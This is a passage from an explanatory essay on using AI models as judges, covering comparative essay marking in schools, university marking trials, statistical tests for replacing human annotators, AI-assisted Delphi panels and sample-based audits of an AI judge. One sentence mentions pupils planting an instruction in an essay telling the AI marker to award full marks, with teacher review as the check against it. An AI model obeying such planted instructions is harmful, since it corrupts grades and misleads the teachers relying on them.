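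*Scalable Delphi* recommends judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between different models, because the final spread is too narrow. But models from different companies have a lot in common, as the AI reviewers' overlapping criticisms of *Nature* papers showed.

### AI judges in schools

No More Marking first asked language models to give each school essay a mark, and they made baffling errors. Asking them to pick the stronger of two essays worked much better. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that in an early trial the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, while people had agreed with one another 87% of the time in the previous comparable assessment. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports 83% agreement in a later assessment with 133,983 human decisions.

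*The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) puts agreement between two people at about 85%, so the AI's agreement with people is close to that. Suppose that in 92% of pairs, a teacher picks the essay most teachers would prefer. Two such teachers would agree on 85% of pairs, and an AI that picked the preferred essay in 89% of pairs would agree with a teacher on 83%. The AI would then make about 11 errors per hundred pairs, and the teacher about 8. This calculation treats all pairs as equally difficult, so it is only a rough guide.

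AI judges also agree with each other more than people do. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who both work for the company, point out that this proves little, because an AI that only measured length would also be very consistent. They offer better evidence that the AI measures writing quality, including scores that rise with pupils' age along the expected curve. But older children also write more, so scores based only on length might follow a similar curve. Comparing essays of equal length would be a stronger test.

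The largest disagreements have mostly turned out to be human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or giving up on bad handwriting. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) explains that when the AI transcribes a handwritten essay, it sometimes improves it, so the judge reads something better than the child wrote. One school using the system wrote that it now plans to limit AI to half the judgements for its youngest pupils, partly because of these transcription problems and partly because teachers no longer saw enough of the children's writing to know how the year group was doing.

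No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and teachers 10%. It says teachers still see every essay twice this way, which gives them a chance to notice if a pupil has written an instruction telling the AI to award full marks.

Universities that ask AI for marks have had worse results. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* reports that AI marks fell in the same degree band as human marks only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. Researchers gave 50 bioscience essays to two versions of ChatGPT in a test described in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). Their paper, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found that the AI marks were higher on average than the human marks and bunched in the middle, because ChatGPT marked weak essays up and strong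 ones down.

Part of that last pattern would appear with any second marker, since an unusually low first mark is often too harsh by chance. But the narrower spread of the AI marks is a real difference. A comparison avoids both problems, because bunched marks can still be in the right order. People then have to decide where to set the pass mark.

### A test for replacing a human judge

Agreement of 83% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this comparison into a rule for deciding when a model may replace a human judge:

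1. At least three people and the model judge the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The organisers leave out one person. For each item, they check whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
3. They calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. They subtract an allowance from the person's share because people cost more. The suggested allowance is 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled judges and 10 for crowd workers.
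5. They test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.
6. They repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the six engineers and a model each accept or reject 100 code changes. The model and engineer 1 give the same verdict on 80. On the other 20, most of the remaining engineers side with engineer 1 fifteen times and with the model five times. The 80 matching verdicts count for both, so the model's share is 85% and the engineer's is 95%. The allowance for experts lowers the engineer's share to 75%, which gives the model a significant lead of ten points (p is about 0.01). If the results are the same for the other five engineers, the model passes, even though it lost three-quarters of its disagreements with each engineer.

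An allowance of 20 points is too large when experts agree this well. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses an allowance that shrinks as agreement rises. It also works when different people have judged different items. The test repeatedly draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the model's and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the model passes if the test shows that disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10%. If the human panel's alpha is 0.6, the mixed panel's must stay above 0.56.

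The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets, with a different selection of models for text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying several prompts gave a model several chances to pass. Results varied widely by task, from restaurant reviews, where every model passed, to judging persuasion, where none did.

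One dataset consisted of labelled photographs with known answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right, and here they were right on 94% of the photographs.

Passing the test means little when the human judges hardly agree with each other. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random starts to pass when alpha, which measures agreement among the human judges, falls below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when alpha is 0.2 or above. If the judges split into two camps, a model can also pass by matching the larger one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that someone could make a model look good by comparing it with weak judges, so readers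 need to know who the judges were.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the people and the model both make. A model that rated version C's way of correcting entries as highly as the six engineers did would easily pass both tests.

### Experts set the standard and check a sample

AI can also help a human panel by redrafting statements, while leaving the judging to the panellists. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, 2026) randomly divided 50 panellists between two Delphi panels on RNA medicines. When a statement failed to reach 75% agreement, people rewrote it for one panel. For the other, an AI system drafted the new wording from the panellists' comments and the literature, and two researchers checked it. The panel with human rewriting finally reached consensus on 26 of 28 statements, and the panel with AI drafts on 24 of 28.

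The AI panel started with more failures, so the share of failed statements that later passed is a fairer comparison. That share was almost the same for the human rewrites (6 of 8) and the AI drafts (11 of 15). But no panel voted again on unchanged statements, so some might have passed without being rewritten. Nello concludes that AI substantially reduced the work, although the study didn't record how long the reviewers spent.

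Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise the evidence for panels of six senior experts. In an earlier phase, the model had reproduced 95% of the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents. It was instructed to use only evidence from before each document appeared, but it may have reproduced some of the conclusions from its training data. Its reasoning also lacked the practical experience that the human experts drew on.

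Experts can still decide what counts as good when a model judges the work. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, the editorial standards stay fixed once experts can apply them consistently. Developers then adjust an AI judge to match the experts' labels. Because the standards are fixed, the developers can't redefine quality as whatever the judge can measure. Finally, they check the judge on answers they didn't use to adjust it.

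On those answers, the judge's F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses and is 1 for perfect results, was 0.86 for neutrality and 0.81 for the type of source cited. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own rubrics did much worse at spotting bad sources. Their kappas with the experts were 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the judge, which used the experts' standards. The agents had a harder task, because the experts defined a bad source partly by categories that the agents never saw. The judge's ratings of how well sourced a whole answer was had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ratings. The paper comes from Forum AI, which builds these judges.

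The accounting firm could use a similar arrangement for its thousand changes. The engineers and an accountant would write the criteria, and an AI judge would apply them. Suppose it accepts 600 changes and rejects 400. The engineers then read 100 from each group, chosen at random and without the AI's verdict. If they find that 80 of the accepted changes are good and 10 of the rejected ones are, the firm can estimate the total:

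600 × 0.80 + 400 × 0.10 = 520 good changes

So about 52% of the changes are good, give or take five points, compared with the 60% that the AI judge accepted. Reading 200 changes takes the engineers 100 hours, while reading all of them would take 500. Without the AI's verdicts, they would have had to read about 300 randomly chosen changes for an equally precise estimate. The firm also learns that about 120 of the accepted changes are bad, which may be too many if any of them could lose a payment. It could have an engineer read every accepted change that affects payments and leave the AI to judge the rest.

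The 80% applies only to the system that wrote these changes. When the firm moves to a newer model, the engineers need to read a fresh sample before anyone relies on the AI judge again, because the new model's bad changes may be harder to spot.
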